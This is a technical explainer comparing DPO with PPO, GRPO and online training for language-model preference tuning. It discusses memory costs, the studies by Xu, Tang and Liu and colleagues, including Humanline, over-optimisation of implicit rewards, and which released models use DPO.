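Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *HUMANLINE*, measured how much time generating text adds to training. They trained Llama 3 8B on fresh samples and on a fixed dataset, using the same loss for both. The loss was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of its group. On four H100 chips, training on fresh samples took more than 12 times as long. This ratio is probably on the high side, because their program wrote eight responses to each prompt to obtain one pair and did not generate and train at the same time. Someone also has to generate the responses in a fixed dataset, but only once, and developers can reuse them for every beta and learning rate they try.

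How much memory DPO saves depends on the kind of reinforcement learning it is compared with. The table uses the earlier estimates of 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one, and assumes every network has 8 billion parameters. It leaves out the memory needed to store intermediate results and to generate text.

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
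|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reference, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with checkable answers | policy | reference | 144 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | policy | none | 128 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, but nearly all of the difference comes from the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Storing the reference log-probabilities reduces DPO's total memory by 11 per cent. Lambert puts this saving at half, which is right for the memory used by the weights but not for the total.

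DPO doesn't use a reward model during training, but developers often use one beforehand to choose the pairs. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to select both their fixed dataset and their fresh pairs. Training a reward model also takes little compute, about one pass over the pairs that DPO would use. DPO's more important advantage is that developers don't have to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes.

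PPO's reputation for instability has some basis. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems. With five attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6 per cent of the introductory problems, and PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered this to 18.0 per cent. The score rose to 44.4 per cent when they rescaled the advantages (how much better each response did than the critic predicted), used larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy.

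DPO has fewer settings than RLHF, but it can ruin a model. When Xu and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on programs from CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the model solved none of the test problems after one pass and often wrote meaningless fragments. Lambert suggests that DPO's beta is in many ways easier to tune than the settings of online methods, because it fixes the KL divergence directly. Beta does fix the divergence at the exact optimum, but in Kruzhilov's experiments the divergence during real training also depended heavily on the learning rate.

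### Responses that nobody compared

In the running example, the policy gives the two responses log-probabilities of −48 and −52, so their total probability is about 1.5 × 10^−21. The DPO and IPO losses constrain only the ratio between the two probabilities, not how the policy distributes the rest. More generally, Kim and colleagues prove that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, it still does so after the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt are multiplied by the same factor and the remaining probability is spread over other responses in any way.

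RLHF takes these other responses into account. The policy generates some of them during training, the reward model scores each one, and the KL penalty discourages those that are unlikely under the reference model. The reward model can score new responses because it accepts any text as input and applies what it learned from the comparisons.

Xu and colleagues claim to prove that DPO has strictly more possible solutions than PPO. In their example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The only comparison prefers the first response to the second. The DPO loss is then

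L = log(1 + (b/a)^beta)

where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first and second responses. The loss is lowest whenever b = 0, so a policy that writes the third response 90 per cent of the time is optimal. PPO can't reach this policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

The example works only because of that zero. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for a reward function that fits the comparisons equally well, which is the policy's own implicit reward. The dataset doesn't determine the third response's value under either method, so many solutions are possible. The one that training finds depends on how the reward model generalises in RLHF, and on how updates to the compared responses affect all the others in DPO.

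Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and PPO with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that never appeared in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unseen responses scores that were too high, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low under PPO.

### DPO against PPO

The same study compared the two methods on conversation and programming. The first three rows of the table are for Llama 2 7B and the last two are for Code Llama 34B. A separate reward model scored the answers on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons. On CodeContests, the model could submit 10 of its 1,000 attempts at each problem. In iterated DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

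| Test | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42 per cent of comparisons with DPO and DPO's answers in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead was smaller against iterated DPO, at 36 per cent to 28 per cent.

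The helpfulness scores exaggerate PPO's advantage over DPO. In SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. For the DPO model in the table, they removed all pairs with two safe answers, so helpfulness decided none of the remaining preferences. An earlier version trained with those pairs scored +2.46 for helpfulness, higher than PPO in the table, although only 80.8 per cent of its answers were safe. PPO scored +4.47 when it started from the same fine-tuned model as that version.

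The programming results favour PPO more clearly, but not at every size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4 per cent of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the fine-tuned model's 30.0. Iterated DPO solved 20.9. DPO may have failed completely on CodeContests because its pairs came from the dataset instead of the model. Xu and colleagues also developed their PPO settings on three of the four tasks in the comparison.

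Later evidence suggests fresh samples explain much of PPO's lead. Liu and colleagues found that DPO scored 25.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with fresh pairs, while GRPO scored 25.1. They gave GRPO only two responses per prompt, so it raised the probability of one and lowered that of the other with equal force, much as DPO does. GRPO might have outperformed DPO with more responses per prompt. The 2026 comparison on school mathematics also favoured online over offline training. Lambert concludes from several studies that DPO and its relatives are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning.

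### Why fresh samples help

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of sampling by using IPO's squared loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labelled a set of existing pairs. The offline policy trained on those pairs. The online policy trained on responses it generated itself, which were labelled by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. The online policy therefore had no additional information about what the judges preferred.

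At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often on all four datasets, and their best results were higher too. The lead was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, betas and training lengths offline but only one setting online, although earlier work had tuned that setting for summarisation. (They print IPO's target as beta/2, but it must be 1/(2 × beta) if a larger beta is to mean stronger regularisation, as they say it does.)

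They then tested five possible explanations. One was that online training covers a wider range of responses, in which case an offline policy should benefit from the same data. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. It did little better than a policy trained on the original dataset, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. A pair therefore seems to be most useful while the policy still writes similar responses.

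Higher-quality responses didn't close the gap either. Offline training on pairs generated by the final online policy produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model. Tang and colleagues see this as a failure of the theory, which in their reading predicts an improvement over whichever policy generated the data.

In theory, IPO's optimum is only guaranteed a win rate of at least 0.5 − beta × KL against the policy that wrote the training data, because it is the best regularised response to that policy. Here KL is the data-writing policy's divergence from the reference model. At beta = 0.1, the bound falls to zero once the divergence reaches 5, so it guarantees nothing. Offline training did improve when the responses came from a model close to the SFT model, where the policy starts.

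Preference models classify more accurately than policies, but this doesn't seem to explain why the online policies wrote better responses. The preference models classified 70 to 90 per cent of the training pairs correctly, compared with about 70 per cent at best for offline policies, measured by their implicit rewards. Policies that classified more accurately didn't write better responses, and the online policies wrote the best ones even though they ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly.

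The last two explanations for the gap were the contrastive loss and small model size. The gap persisted with a non-contrastive loss and with larger policies, although none of the models was state of the art.

Liu and colleagues later confirmed that training can use slightly outdated samples. Their online DPO worked best when the policy generated new responses every 32 steps instead of every step.

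### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A policy is over-optimised when its score on the training objective keeps improving but its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second on its labels, then optimised responses against the second model and tracked the first model's score. The formula relating that score to the amount of optimisation differed between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses. In both cases, the formula's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the second model.

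DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward is also an imperfect estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC at different levels of KL divergence, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. IPO's fixed target doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the margin between compared responses, and the policy's other outputs can still change.

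Online training has the same problem. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, both online and offline. The smaller preference model also became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the preference model's training data.

The study of the three losses did not test larger models, but Pipano and colleagues have since observed a similar decline in a Llama 3 model after repeated passes of DPO. The decline does not show up in the training loss, so developers have to evaluate the policy's own responses to decide when to stop training.

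### Collecting pairs from the policy

Developers can reduce these problems with iterated DPO, in which each round's policy also becomes the next round's reference model. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, 86.7 per cent of answers were safe after one such round and 99.7 per cent after two. Kim and colleagues recommend iterated DPO because it moves both the reference model and the training data towards better responses.

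Iterated DPO keeps DPO's simple loss but gives up much of the time DPO saves, because it needs a judge and a lot of generated text. It's still easier to engineer than reinforcement learning that generates and trains at every step, because developers can produce a whole round of responses at once.

Some developers mix fresh and existing responses. According to Lambert, including some of the model's own responses helped in Tülu 3. Later work for Olmo 3 suggested that the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than which models wrote them. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tang and colleagues, but Olmo 3 learned from much stronger models, so it may have learned things from its pairs that it could not have learned from its own samples.

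### Humanline

Liu and colleagues, including Ethayarajh, who co-developed KTO, try to get the benefits of online training from a fixed dataset. Their method, Humanline, adds a part of prospect theory that KTO left out, which is people's tendency to overweight extreme outcomes. In the paper's example, a 20 per cent chance of winning $100 feels like 30 per cent, while a 60 per cent chance of winning $50 feels like 50 per cent.

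Humanline treats a response's log-ratio as the outcome. Liu and colleagues argue that training should use each response as often as people think the model produces it. They expect samples from the current policy to be closer to this perceived distribution than samples from a better or worse model, which would explain the advantage of online training. They also prove that clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, as PPO and GRPO do, is a limiting case of sampling with a perceptual bias.

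However, the proof provides little evidence about people. It models perceptual bias as a random threshold with a parameter that lies between 0 and 1 for most people. Clipping appears only when that parameter goes to infinity and the threshold stops being random. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of a model's responses, and they acknowledge that prospect theory may not apply to those probabilities.

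The method makes two changes to a loss that has a reference model. Every k steps, it copies the policy's weights into the reference model after computing the loss but before updating the policy, so with k = 1 the reference model is always one update behind. It also clips each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before computing the loss. For example, a token whose probability falls from 40 to 5 per cent has a log-ratio of −2.1, which the method clips to −1.5, so the token contributes no gradient.

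Copying the weights at k = 1 makes the DPO margin measure only the effect of the last update, so the margin normally stays close to zero. At beta = 0.1, every pair then has a weight of about 0.05, however far the policy has moved since training began. Beta no longer keeps the policy near the SFT model, and the weight no longer shrinks to protect the policy from the kind of collapse that Rafailov and colleagues saw with unlikelihood training. Stability depends instead on clipping, the learning rate and the length of training.

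The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The standard error is about 1.3 points where the paper reports it.

| Loss | Fixed dataset | Fixed dataset, Humanline | Fresh samples | Fresh samples, Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

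With Humanline, the fixed dataset gave about the same results as fresh samples for all three losses, but this depends on the length correction. Without the correction, Humanline raised KTO's score only from 14.1 to 14.7 per cent, compared with 19.5 for fresh samples. For Gemma 2 27B trained with DPO, Humanline scored 67.5 against 66.5 for fresh samples with the correction, and 61.4 against 74.2 without it.

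Most of the improvement came from copying the weights, although matching online training also required clipping. The online runs reset the reference model after every round, while the ordinary offline runs never changed it, so some of the apparent benefit of fresh samples may come from updating the reference model. In the study by Xu and colleagues, PPO also improved when the reference model was updated along with the policy.

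The choice of dataset still matters. Gemma 2 27B reached 67.5 per cent with responses from Gemma 2 9B but only 56.3 with responses from Llama 3 8B. Results were also significantly worse when Liu and colleagues trained on the quarter of the data least likely under the reference model, where the average log-probability per token ranged from −1.03 to −0.36. The averages for the responses in the running pair would be even lower, at −2.5 and −1.85.

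Humanline GRPO took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, but less than a sixth as long as online training. In a second experiment, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems, with rewards mainly for correct answers. Generating responses every 64 steps instead of every step made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but with Humanline the model solved 59.3 per cent of the test problems, the same as with fully online training. Copying the weights at every step made training collapse, so the weights were copied every 12 to 24 steps. The responses still came from recent versions of the policy, so this result doesn't show that a completely fixed dataset would be enough for mathematics.

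### Use in released models

Several openly released models from 2025 and 2026 use DPO or a close relative as one stage of training. The details for SmolLM 3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3 come from Lambert.

| Model | Preference stage | Place in training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (July 2025) | DPO-type training on reasoning traces | after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | DPO on reasoning traces | between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
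| LFM2 (November 2025) | length-normalised DPO on partly fresh data | before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | DPO combined with a classification loss on single responses | one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model |
| Instella-MoE (2026) | DPO | between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

In Olmo 3, LFM2 and Instella-MoE, the later reinforcement learning uses checkable rewards. Liu and colleagues describe the standard practice for mathematical reasoning as online training that rewards only a correct final answer. A program that checks answers removes the need for a learned reward model, and avoiding that model was one of the main reasons to choose DPO. If the check is sound, the program also keeps scoring correctly as the policy changes. Many qualities of a good answer, such as tone or clarity, have no such check, so developers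 still need preference data for them.

Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, considers DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He finds it most useful in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data comes from many different teacher models, and thinks it may help less when the earlier training is cleaner. He thinks most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He also expects the tools companies build to train reasoning models to make reinforcement learning on preferences more reliable and keep it ahead of DPO.
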